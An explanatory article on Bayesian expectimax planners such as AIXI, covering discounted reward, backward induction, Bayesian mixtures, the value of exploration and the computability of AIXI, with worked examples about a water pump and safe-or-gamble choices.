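# Bayesian expectimax planning and the discount factor: how an ideal agent weighs long-term risk

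## Agents, environments and discounted reward

A Bayesian expectimax planner is an idealised agent from decision theory and the theory of artificial intelligence. It assigns a probability to each way its environment might work, looks ahead through its possible actions and what might follow from them, and takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. Later rewards count for less in this total, and the discount factor (written γ), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The best-known planner of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter set out in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* in 2000. AIXI can't be built, because no computer program can carry out its calculation exactly. Researchers still study it because its definition is precise enough for them to prove things about how such an agent would behave, including what it would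 do when an action might lose it all future reward.

### The interaction loop

The model splits the world into an agent and an environment, and time into steps. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a single number measuring how well the agent is doing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) illustrates this with a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network, and its observations are the readings of its cameras and other sensors. The theory does not specify where the reward comes from. It could come from a human supervisor, or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

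Suppose an agent runs a water pump and chooses slow or fast at each step. Its observation is a gauge reading, either "flow" or "jam", and its reward is the amount of water delivered. A slow step always delivers 1. A fast step delivers 3 if the pump keeps flowing and 0 if it jams, and any jam clears before the next step. The probability that a fast step jams is 0.2 if it is the first step or follows a slow one, and 0.6 if it follows another fast one.

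The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. After three steps it might read: fast, flow, 3; fast, jam, 0; slow, flow, 1. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every possible history. "Always slow" is a policy, and so is "fast, unless the last step was fast". An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward for every history and action. The delivery figures and jam probabilities above make up the pump's whole environment. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of each history. For example, under "always fast", the probability that the pump flows on the first step and jams on the second is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

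Both rules take the entire history as input, which makes the setting broader than the usual one in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning from reward by trial and error. Most work in that field assumes a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation and the current action determine the probabilities of what comes next. Even the pump example violates this assumption, because the agent cannot tell from a reading of "flow" how fast the pump was running and so has to remember. Leike's setting also allows traps, which are situations that the agent cannot leave and that give it little or no reward.

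### Discounted reward and value

An agent that never stops may collect infinite total reward under many different policies, and it then can't rank those policies by their totals. This is one of several reasons to give later rewards less weight. A discount function assigns a weight to each time step. Under geometric discounting, the most common kind, the weight is multiplied by the same factor γ < 1 at every step, so the present step has weight 1, the next has γ, and the one after that has γ². At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. It counts for about 0.90 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.001 at γ = 0.5.

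The value of a policy, given the history so far, is the expected discounted sum of future reward:

V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If the reward is r at every step, the agent faces the same future after each step, so V = r + γV, which gives V = r/(1−γ). A constant reward of 1 is therefore worth 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

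For the pump, "always slow" yields a reward of 1 per step. A fast step yields 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average after a slow step and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 after a fast one. Alternating speeds, starting with fast, yields 2.4 and then 1 in each pair of steps. At γ = 0.9, the first pair is worth 2.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.3. Each later pair is worth 0.9² = 0.81 times the one before it, so the total is 3.3/(1 − 0.81), or about 17.4.

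| Policy | Value at γ = 0.1 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 1.11 | 10.0 |
| Always fast | 2.53 | 13.2 |
| Alternate, fast first | 2.53 (slightly lower) | 17.4 |

Right after a fast step, another fast step gives a higher immediate reward than a slow one (1.2 against 1). An agent with γ = 0.1 therefore always runs the pump fast, though the total discounted reward is only slightly higher (2.533 against 2.525). An agent with γ = 0.9 gives up 0.2 now because a slow step doubles the expected reward of the next fast step. The two agents have the same information about the pump and differ only in how much they weigh future reward.

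All the worked examples that follow use this scale, on which the present step has weight 1 and a steady reward r is worth r/(1−γ). Much of the technical literature uses a different scale. Leike, for example, keeps each reward between 0 and 1 and divides the discounted sum by the total weight of all the steps still to come, so that values also lie between 0 and 1. With geometric discounting, this amounts to multiplying by 1−γ. If we also divide the pump's rewards by 3 to fit the range, the values of the three policies at γ = 0.9 are 0.33, 0.44 and 0.58, in the same order as before. The rescaling changes no decision, but it can mislead readers who compare values across discount factors. On the 0-to-1 scale, a steady reward of 1 has value 1 whatever γ is, while a single reward of 1 received now falls in value from 0.1 at γ = 0.9 to 0.01 at γ = 0.99. On the scale used here, the single reward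 stays at 1 and the steady one grows from 10 to 100. On both scales, the steady reward is worth 10 times the single one at γ = 0.9 and 100 times at γ = 0.99.

### Belief, preference and choice

The pump's agent knew the odds of a jam, so it faced what Leike calls a planning problem, in which the true environment is known and the only difficulty is working out the best policy. Acting well in an unknown environment is a harder and more general problem. A Bayesian agent handles it by assigning a credence to each environment in a list of candidates and shifting credence towards those that best predicted its observations.

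This gives the model three separate parts. Belief is the agent's probabilities over environments, preference is discounted reward, and choice is taking the action with the highest value given the other two. The model is useful largely because one can change belief or preference while holding the other fixed, and so study the effect of γ alone. For example, an agent that runs the pump fast at every step may be impatient, with a γ of 0.1. It may instead be quite patient, with a γ of 0.9, but wrongly believe that the chance of a jam is always 0.2, and so value "always fast" at 24 and alternating at only 17.4. An observer who saw only the actions could not tell whether the agent was impatient or mistaken, but the model represents impatience and mistaken belief separately.

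Exploration, meaning actions that an agent takes for what it will learn from them, needs no fourth part. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), explains that information that helps the agent earn more later already has value in the sum, and that the agent stops exploring once it is sure enough of its environment. The paper calls AIXI optimal in the sense that it has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones, though it does not collect the most reward in every environment.

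None of this describes how a mind works inside. When Hutter claims that his theory "formally" solves the problem of intelligence, he means that it defines the solution rigorously and uniquely, not that it finds the solution in a reasonable time. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a significant gap between AIXI and current AI practice, and compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but doesn't specify how to build a modern one.

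Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) argue in *Exploratory Engineering in AI* that studying an ideal agent can help with safety even though nobody can build one. Testing and formal verification apply only to particular systems that already exist, whereas a mathematical description of a whole class of agents lets researchers look for hazards in advance. As a precedent, they cite Butler Lampson, who used theoretical models to identify the "confinement problem" in computer security in 1973. They grant that some experts see little promise in approximating AIXI as a route to human-level AI, but point out that the hazards they discuss do not depend on infinite computing power. The argument seems sound, but a result about an ideal reward-maximiser applies to a real system only to the extent that the real system also pursues long-run reward competently, and the theory cannot establish how far it does.

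The agent-environment loop also assumes that the agent affects the environment only through its actions, and that the environment affects the agent only through observations and rewards. Leike calls this the dualistic model and observes that it suits a program playing chess or Go. It fits a robot badly, because a robot's processor is part of the world and can overheat or lose power. The problem is worse for AIXI, which considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so no environment it considers contains an AIXI. The dualistic assumption matters when asking what the agent would do about damage or shutdown.

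### Origins of the model

The discounted sum comes from economics. Paul Samuelson wrote it down in 1937, in "A Note on Measurement of Utility", with continuous time and a weight of e^(−πt) on satisfaction at time t, where π is a constant rate (over steps of length one, this is geometric discounting with γ = e^(−π)). *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson wanted to measure how much satisfaction people get from income. To recover this from observed behaviour, he imagined a person spreading a sum of money over time, and he used the discounting formula as a step in that procedure. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. This objection applies to real people, but not to an ideal agent, which is defined as maximising the sum. Samuelson also noted that the formula makes satisfaction at each moment depend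 only on what the person consumes at that moment. This matters less in the agent model, where the reward at one step can depend on anything in the history, as it does with the pump.

The quantity to maximise came from economics, and Richard Bellman worked out how to maximise it over many steps. Comparing every possible sequence of decisions quickly becomes impractical, since two actions over thirty steps already make more than a billion sequences. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) proposed choosing only what to do now, given the present state. His principle of optimality holds that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it produced. He also introduced the term "policy" for a sequence of decisions and, where chance plays a part, measured a policy by its average return.

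In one of Bellman's examples, someone owns two gold mines and one delicate machine. At each stage the machine can work in either mine, where it digs out a fixed fraction of the remaining gold with some probability and otherwise breaks beyond repair. Each choice therefore risks all the gold not yet dug. Bellman's solution is to use the machine in the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss, though he mentions a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro which shows that this rule fails in more complicated problems. The problem has no discount factor, but later gold still counts for less because the machine may break before it can be dug.

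Bellman's methods require the planner to know the probabilities of outcomes. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) addressed where such probabilities come from. He assigned each sequence of symbols a prior probability based on the length of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) print it. Sequences with short programs therefore start out more probable. According to History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory*, he had described the results at a Caltech conference in 1960. In 1964 he acknowledged that he had few rigorous proofs. His theory dealt with prediction and did not include actions or reward.

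Hutter built AIXI by joining two theories that *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes as otherwise unconnected. He wrote that there was "nothing remarkable or new" in the decision-theoretic half, and traced its look-ahead method as far back as von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory, where it already appears as a special case. The new step was to replace the known probabilities in that method with a version of Solomonoff's universal distribution, extended to cover actions.

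Hutter used a series of chess games to explain why the agent should add up future reward. If the only reward comes at the end of a won game, an agent that maximises only its next reward has nothing to guide most of its moves and plays very badly. It needs to look ahead much further than the length of a typical game, but the example doesn't settle how much further or how to weight the rewards. Hutter presented his theory as free of parameters, but his abstract lists "the horizon problem" among its topics. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, stated that for tasks without a fixed end the trade-off between near and distant reward has no unique best solution, so someone has to choose a discounting scheme.

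Raising the discount factor γ can make an agent more or less willing to take risks, depending on whether it already has a steady stream of reward. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 makes such a stream ten times as valuable relative to a single reward now. The agent therefore has ten times the reason to gamble for the stream if it lacks it, or to avoid anything that could end the stream if it already has it.

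## How expectimax picks an action when the environment is known

An agent that knows its environment can calculate exactly when to gamble for higher future rewards. Suppose it can choose "safe" or "gamble" at each step. Choosing safe gives a reward of 0.5 and lets the agent choose again. Choosing gamble gives a reward of 0 for that step. After that, there is an equal chance that the agent receives 1 at every later step or 0.5 at every later step, regardless of what it does. The agent knows these rewards and probabilities from the start, but not how the gamble will turn out.

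### Working backwards from the last step

The possible futures form a tree of choice nodes, where the agent picks an action, and chance nodes, where the environment returns a percept (an observation and a reward). The value of a chance node is the probability-weighted average of what can follow it. The value of a choice node is the value of its best action, because the agent will take that action if it gets there. Each value depends on values further down the tree, so the calculation starts at the last step, after which there is nothing more to gain, and works back to the present. This procedure is called backward induction, and the name "expectimax" refers to the alternating expectations and maxima.

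The first case is an agent that does not discount and has a fixed number of steps left. With one step left, safe gives a reward of 0.5 and gamble gives 0, so the agent chooses safe. With two steps left, safe gives 0.5 now and leads to the one-step problem, which adds another 0.5, for a total of 1.0. Gamble gives 0 now and then either 1 or 0.5, for an average of 0.75. Each later row of the table reuses the best value from the row above it.

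| Steps left | Safe now, best choices after | Gamble now | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Safe |
| 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.75 | Safe |
| 3 | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | 1.5 | Either |
| 4 | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 | 2.25 | Gamble |
| 5 | 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75 | 3.0 | Gamble |

Gambling lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 once and raises its expected reward by 0.25 at each later step. The agent therefore gains overall only if there are more than two later steps.

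The same reasoning applies to an agent that discounts and never stops. The later steps have a total weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1−γ). Gambling is better when this weight is greater than 2, which happens when γ > 2/3. At γ = 0.9, gambling at once is worth 0.9 × 0.75/0.1 = 6.75 and playing safe forever is worth 5. At γ = 0.5, gambling is worth 0.75 and playing safe is worth 1. The agent gains nothing by waiting, because it faces the same choice at the next step, and delaying a worthwhile gamble shrinks its advantage by a factor of γ.

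### The recursion and the unrolled formula

Backward induction applies one rule over and over. Write h for the history so far, a for an action, e for a percept and r for the reward that e contains. Write ν(e | h, a) for the probability that the environment ν returns e after history h and action a, and hae for the history h with that action and percept added. The optimal value V*(h) then satisfies:

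V*(h) = maxₐ Q(h, a)

Q(h, a) = Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · [ r + γV*(hae) ]

Q(h, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The sum over e is the averaging at a chance node, and the maximum over a is the decision at a choice node. If the agent's life has a last step, V* is 0 after it, so the calculation can start there. These equations are the Bellman recursion. A version for any given policy replaces the maximum with an average over the actions the policy might take.

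Leike writes the recursion for arbitrary discount functions and on the 0-to-1 scale. Let γₜ be the weight of step t, and let Γₜ be the total weight of step t and all later steps. Then:

Q(h, a) = (1/Γₜ) · Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · [ γₜr + Γₜ₊₁V*(hae) ]

Under geometric discounting, dividing the bracket by Γₜ gives (1−γ)r + γV*(hae), which is the earlier rule multiplied through by 1−γ. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) replaces the geometric equation with the general form in one step of a proof, which extends the paper's results to discount weights that fall faster than geometrically.

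Substituting the recursion into itself gives a single formula for the next m steps, numbered from 0:

V*(h) = max Σ ν(e₀ | h, a₀) · max Σ ν(e₁ | ha₀e₀, a₁) · … · max Σ ν(eₘ₋₁ | …, aₘ₋₁) · [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵐ⁻¹rₘ₋₁ ]

Each maximum is over the action in the probability that follows it, and each sum is over the percept in that same probability. The bracket at the end is the discounted reward along one complete path through the tree. For an agent that never stops, m goes to infinity. With two undiscounted steps of safe-or-gamble, the formula gives the larger of 0.5 + 0.5 for safe and ½(0 + 1) + ½(0 + 0.5) for gamble, as in the table.

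The recursion and the formula agree as long as the probabilities at every chance node add up to 1. Leike considers environments in which they add up to less, and the shortfall can be read as the chance that the environment ends. In his example, one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward ε, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the recursion, the first action has value 1, so the agent takes it. The unrolled formula multiplies the whole bracket by the probability of the whole path. No path continues after the first action, so with a horizon of two or more steps that action has value 0 and the agent takes ε. In effect, the formula counts only the rewards on paths that never end. Leike prefers the recursion because the unrolled version is even harder to compute, but the example alone is reason enough to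 treat the recursion as the definition of value.

### Plans that react to what happens

In the example above, the agent has nothing left to decide after it gambles. Suppose instead that gambling takes one step, gives no reward during that step, and opens a new source of reward. This source either always gives 1 per step or always gives 0, with equal probability. The agent sees which it is, and at every later step it can use the new source or return to the safe action.

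Over four undiscounted steps, the best policy is to open the source, then stay with it if it pays and return to safe if it doesn't. Each of the last three steps then yields 1 or 0.5 with equal chance, for an expected total of 2.25. An agent that had to fix all its actions in advance could not do this. If it opened the source first, it would average 0.5 at each later step whichever action it had chosen, for a total of 1.5. Its best sequence is to play safe four times, for a total of 2.0.

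In the unrolled formula, fixing the action sequence in advance amounts to moving all the maxima in front of all the sums. Moving them behind all the sums is the opposite mistake, because it gives the value of an agent that knows every outcome before it acts. Such an agent would open the source only when doing so would earn 3, and would otherwise earn 2, for an average of 2.5 that no real policy can reach. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) therefore requires the averages and maxima to be taken in chronological order, so that each action can depend on earlier percepts but not later ones.

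He also states that an agent could find the same actions by comparing complete policies and choosing the one with the highest expected reward. Backward induction is far quicker. With 2 actions and 4 possible percepts, a three-step policy must specify an action for 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 situations, so there are 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) policies. The tree for the same problem has only 8³ = 512 paths.

### Expectimax and minimax

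Donald Michie proposed this kind of search in 1966 as a variation on minimax, the standard method for two-player games such as chess. A minimax player also works backwards through a tree and takes the maximum at its own moves, but it takes the minimum at its opponent's moves because it assumes the opponent will do whatever hurts it most.

In the original safe-or-gamble problem, a minimax agent assumes that the gamble will lead to 0.5 a step. Gambling then loses 0.5 and gains nothing, so the agent plays safe at every horizon and discount factor. The expectimax agent also gives weight to the good outcome, so its choice depends on γ.

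Expectimax and minimax coincide when the environment is a perfect opponent. Such an opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the agent, so that reply has probability 1 and the average over replies equals its value. Hutter shows that an expectimax agent that knows it faces such an opponent plays the minimax strategy, provided it looks ahead to the end of the game. Against an opponent that makes predictable errors, the agent departs from minimax to exploit them. An expectimax agent is therefore cautious about the worst case only if its probabilities or rewards make it so.

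### The cost of looking ahead

With 2 actions and 4 percepts, each extra step multiplies the number of paths by 8. Ten steps make 8¹⁰ paths, or about 1.07 billion. A computer that checked a billion paths a second would finish in about a second, but would need more than 36 years for twenty steps. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) calls the exact calculation unacceptable for all but tiny numbers of steps, and replaces it with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all.

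Safe-or-gamble takes much less computation because different histories often lead to the same situation. The agent is always in one of three situations (it has not gambled, it has won or it has lost), so backward induction needs only three values per step, however long the horizon. The general setting doesn't allow this shortcut because, as Hutter points out, it treats each complete history as a separate state, and no state occurs twice in the agent's life. He considers an agent that lives for about 2³² steps and has about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible action-percept pairs, so it could try only a minute fraction of them.

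An agent can also stop the search after m steps, and discounting limits what it loses. Leike proves that ignoring all reward from step m onwards changes any policy's value on the 0-to-1 scale by at most Γₘ/Γ₀, the share of the total discount weight after the cutoff. Each ignored reward is at most 1, so together they add at most Γₘ to the discounted sum, which is divided by Γ₀ to give the value. Under geometric discounting, this share is γᵐ.

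A more patient agent has to search a much larger tree. To bring the share in the bound below 0.01, an agent with γ = 0.9 has to look 44 steps ahead, and one with γ = 0.99 has to look 459 steps ahead. This number of steps is called the effective horizon. With 8 branches per step, even the 44-step tree has about 5 × 10³⁹ paths.

A search that stops too early can also change the decision. In safe-or-gamble, an agent with γ = 0.9 has to look four steps ahead to find that gambling is better. It needs seven steps at γ = 0.7 and twelve at γ = 0.67, which is just above the threshold. The loss can still be small. An agent with γ = 0.7 that looks only six steps ahead plays safe forever and gets 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, where gambling would have given 0.525. The bound on the loss is 0.7⁶, or about 0.118.

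A plan that is nearly optimal today may be far from optimal later. At γ = 0.9, a plan that gives up all reward from step 44 onwards loses less than 0.01 in value as judged now, but loses everything as judged from step 44. Leike notes that a policy within ε of the best at the start need not stay within ε later, whereas a policy that is exactly optimal at the start takes optimal actions in every history it can reach.

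### When an optimal policy exists

The calculation so far assumes that a best policy exists. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that one does if the agent has finitely many actions and percepts, its rewards are bounded and its discount weights have a finite sum. There may be several best policies, as in the three-step problem above, and the agent can then choose any of them.

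The proof that an optimal policy exists uses the fact that distant steps hardly matter. Two policies that agree for the first t steps can differ in value only through what happens afterwards, which counts for less and less as t grows, with its weight shrinking towards 0. This makes value a continuous function of the policy. With finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many ways to behave over the first t steps, for any t, so the set of policies is compact. A continuous function on a compact set always reaches its maximum, so at least one policy achieves the highest possible value.

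Each condition rules out a different failure. If there were infinitely many actions and action number n gave a reward of 1 − 1/n, every action would have a better one. The agent could still get as close to 1 as it liked, and Lattimore and Hutter expect many results to hold in this approximate form. If rewards could grow by 20% a step, a discount factor of 0.9 would not keep the sum finite, because each discounted reward would be 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times the one before.

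Discount weights without a finite sum cause worse trouble, and Lattimore and Hutter warn that even approximately optimal policies may then not exist. In an example from Hutter's 2003 paper, headed "Immortal agents are lazy", an agent that works for s days in a row without reward can then take s² days of holiday at a reward of 1 a day. If it lives for 110 days and does not discount, its best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. Repeatedly working two days and resting four would earn only about 73. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work before its first holiday, and an agent that lives forever puts the holiday off forever and earns nothing. Geometric discounting removes the problem because a longer holiday eventually stops being worth the wait. At γ = 0.9, the best policy is to work for three days, rest for nine and start again.

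## Planning over a Bayesian mixture of environments

In every version of safe-or-gamble, the agent knew the odds in advance. An agent that doesn't know its environment has no single ν to put into the recursion. A Bayesian agent instead uses the mixture ξ, an average of all the environments it considers possible, weighted by its credence in each. The mixture is itself an environment, so the agent can plan in it by the same backward induction.

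### Weights, updates and predictions

Suppose the agent with the water pump considers two environments possible. Under "strain", a fast step jams with probability 0.2 after a slow step and 0.6 after another fast one. Under "no strain", every fast step jams with probability 0.2. The agent starts with a weight of 0.5 on each, and these starting weights are its prior. The mixture gives a sequence of percepts the weighted average of the probabilities that the candidates give it:

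ξ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ)

As percepts come in, the agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each prior weight by the probability that the environment gave to the percepts so far, then divides by the total so that the weights again add up to 1:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(percepts in h | actions in h) / ξ(percepts in h | actions in h)

On a first fast step, both candidates give a jam the same probability, so the weights stay at 0.5 whatever happens. On a second fast step, the mixture probability of a jam is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the pump jams, the weight on "strain" rises to 0.5 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.75. If it doesn't jam, that weight falls to 0.5 × 0.4/0.6 = 1/3. An agent that always runs the pump slowly never changes its weights, because both candidates give the same probabilities for slow steps.

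For the next percept, the agent averages the candidates' predictions using the updated weights:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

After the jam, the predicted probability that another fast step jams is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, up from 0.4. The mixture's prediction therefore changes with experience, even though each candidate's probabilities are fixed.

To count as an environment, the mixture must give percept probabilities that add up to 1 at each step and do not depend on later actions. Veness and colleagues state this as a single condition: adding up the probabilities of n percepts over every possible last percept must give the probability of the first n−1. Each candidate meets the condition. The mixture does too, because adding over percepts and averaging over candidates give the same result in either order. The agent can therefore put ξ into the Bellman recursion:

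V*(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [ r + γV*(hae) ]

The longer history hae includes the new percept, so every node further down the tree uses updated weights. The plan therefore accounts for what the agent will have learned by the time it makes each choice.

The mixture's predictions soon become accurate if the true environment μ is among the candidates. Veness and colleagues, adapting a proof by Hutter, show that the expected sum of its squared prediction errors over the agent's whole life is at most −ln w(μ). This bound is 0.69 when the prior weight w(μ) is one half and only 13.8 when it is one in a million. It holds because the mixture ξ includes the term w(μ)·μ, so ξ assigns every sequence of percepts at least w(μ) times its true probability. If the true environment is not among the candidates, the bound grows by a term that measures how badly the best candidate fits. In either case, the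 bound covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes. Leike points out that the agent learns the value of its own policy but may never test a better one that it wrongly rates as worse.

### What information is worth

Suppose an agent has a familiar option that gives a reward of 0.6 per step and an untried one. With probability 0.2, the untried option gives 1 at every step, and otherwise it always gives 0. One try reveals which, and the agent can then return to the familiar option.

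Staying with the familiar option is worth 0.6/(1−γ). A try pays 0.2 on average. From the next step on, the agent earns 1 a step with probability 0.2 and 0.6 a step with probability 0.8, an average of 0.68. Trying is therefore worth 0.2 + 0.68γ/(1−γ). Multiplying both values by 1−γ shows that trying is better when:

0.2 + 0.48γ > 0.6

Trying the new option is better than staying put when γ is greater than 5/6. Trying it lowers expected reward by 0.4 now and raises it by 0.08 at each later step, so the discount weights of the later steps must add up to more than 5. At γ = 0.9 they add up to 9, and trying is worth 6.32, compared with 6 for staying put. At γ = 0.8 they add up to only 4, so the agent never tries the new option.

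Trying the new option helps only because the agent can act on the result. Suppose an agent averaged the two environments once and then treated 0.2 as the new option's payoff at every future step. It would value the option at 2 when γ = 0.9 and would never try it. The Bayesian agent's tree contains a branch on which the new option has paid 1, and its best action there is to keep using it. If the agent couldn't go back to the old option, trying the new one would be worth only 0.2/(1−γ), which is less than the old option's 0.6/(1−γ) for every γ.

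Many learning algorithms encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the reward for novel or unpredictable observations. The Bayesian agent needs no bonus to explore. If the new option could yield a reward of at most 0.5, the Bayesian agent would not try it at any discount factor, however uncertain it was about the reward, because no result would change what it did next. A large enough novelty bonus would make an agent try it anyway. Leike describes a more extreme case, an agent that seeks only observations it finds hard to predict. Random noise distracts such an agent from finding out which environment it is in.

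### Fixed policies and best policies

A fixed policy's value is linear in the environment, so its value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments. Take "try once, then keep the better option" at γ = 0.9. If the new option gives a reward of 1, this policy has a value of 10. If it gives 0, the agent receives nothing for one step and then 0.6 per step, for a value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5.4 = 6.32, the same as before. After some experience, the same rule holds with the updated weights.

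The optimal value in a mixture, by contrast, can be lower than the average of the optimal values in its environments, but never higher. The uninformed agent has to follow one policy in all of them, and in each one that policy does at most as well as the best policy for that environment. In the example, an agent that already knew its environment would get 10 in the good case and 6 in the bad one, for an average of 6.8, while the uninformed agent gets only 6.32 (on the 0-to-1 scale, 0.68 against 0.632). The difference, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, is the expected loss from a try that finds nothing. Hutter had stated both general results without proof, and Leike supplies the proofs.

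The table shows the four values at γ = 0.9 as the weight on the good environment changes.

| Weight on "pays 1" | Never try | Try once, keep the better | Best uninformed policy | Average of informed agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 5.40 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.1 | 6.00 | 5.86 | 6.00 | 6.40 |
| 0.2 | 6.00 | 6.32 | 6.32 | 6.80 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 7.70 | 7.70 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

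The best uninformed value stays at 6 until the weight reaches about 0.13, then rises linearly to 10. The curve is convex, meaning that it never goes above the straight line between any two of its points. The agent considers the option worth trying once the weight passes the bend at 0.13. The bend moves to about 0.43 at γ = 0.5 and to about 0.015 at γ = 0.99, so a very patient agent will test an option that it believes has more than a 98% chance of failing.

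### AIXI's prior

AIXI applies this method to all lower semicomputable environments. An environment is lower semicomputable if some program can compute increasing lower bounds that converge to its probabilities, even if nobody can tell how close the latest bound is. This class includes every computable environment and some that may stop producing percepts. The mixture of all these environments is also lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class.

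Each environment ν has a prior weight of about 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal Turing machine. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. AIXI is the agent that acts optimally in this mixture.

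Veness and colleagues also give an equivalent definition in terms of programs. It considers every program that, given the agent's past actions as input, outputs exactly the percepts the agent has seen, and it gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. The weight of a possible future is the total weight of the programs that go on to produce it, and AIXI runs expectimax over these futures. The programs are deterministic, so a random environment appears as a large family of programs that share the same rules but contain different strings of stored random bits.

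The example's weights of 0.2 and 0.8 could arise if only two environments still fit the history, and the one in which the new option gives a reward of 1 takes two more bits to describe. Its weight is then a quarter of the other's. If the difference were three bits, the weights would be 1/9 and 8/9. Since 1/9 is below the 0.13 needed at γ = 0.9, the agent would never try the option.

A difference of one bit can easily come from the choice of universal machine. Any such machine can run another's programs through a fixed-length interpreter, so changing machines alters each complexity by at most a constant. Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often treat the choice as irrelevant for this reason, though it may matter in practice. The choice can matter because an agent may have to decide whether to try something long before it has enough evidence to outweigh a difference of a few bits in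 the prior.

### What Bayes-optimality means

A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest possible value in the mixture after every history. A fixed policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments, using the agent's weights, so a Bayes-optimal policy maximizes this average. It need not be the best policy in any single environment. In the example, trying the new option is Bayes-optimal at γ = 0.9, but in the bad environment it earns 5.4, while never trying it earns 6.

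Bayes-optimality therefore depends on the prior. Refusing to try is Bayes-optimal for an agent that gives the good environment a weight of 0.1, while trying is Bayes-optimal for one that gives it a weight of 0.2. Even when the two agents face the same options, at most one of them acts as an informed agent would.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This standard doesn't depend on the prior, but Leike shows that for a class of environments as large as AIXI's, every policy meets it, including policies that behave absurdly. For any two policies that differ, the class contains an environment that favors the first and another that favors the second. Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto-optimal therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

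Veness and colleagues wrote in 2010 that AIXI would rapidly learn an accurate model of its environment, which is right for the actions it takes. Their further claim that it would go on to act optimally is too strong, because a Bayesian agent may stop exploring too soon, and Leike constructs priors under which AIXI behaves very badly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, because its candidate environments are arguably the most general. This reasonably describes the breadth of the class, but it does not make any particular prior over the class the right one.

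### Whether anything can compute AIXI

No program computes AIXI's actions exactly, whichever universal machine defines its prior. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this by contradiction. If such a program existed, an environment could run it and give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what the program predicts. Once the agent does anything else, the environment would give a reward of 1 at every later step.

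This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive prior weight w. By assumption AIXI always does what the program predicts, so it keeps earning 0. Its predictions about its own policy become accurate, and the value it expects from continuing falls towards 0. Its observations are always consistent with the adversarial environment, so that environment's weight never falls below w. Deviating from the program's prediction is then always worth at least w to AIXI on the 0-to-1 scale. Eventually this exceeds the value of continuing, so AIXI deviates, which contradicts the assumption.

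A weaker requirement is limit computability. A function is limit computable if some program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, although it may never be possible to tell that it has settled. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to be of any use in guiding practical research. They show that AIXI in its original form fails this test too, for two reasons:

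- Two actions may have exactly the same value. Estimates that keep improving will eventually show that one value is larger, if it is, but they can never confirm that two values are equal.
- With an infinite horizon, the original definition uses the unrolled formula, which counts only the rewards on paths that never end.

Leike and Hutter fix both problems. Their agent accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best, so it does not have to detect exact ties, and it computes value with the Bellman recursion, which counts all rewards, including those received before an environment stops. The resulting agent is limit-computable, discounts over an infinite horizon, and stays within ε of the optimal value. This does not make it practical, since limit computability sets no bound on how long the program may take to settle on an action.

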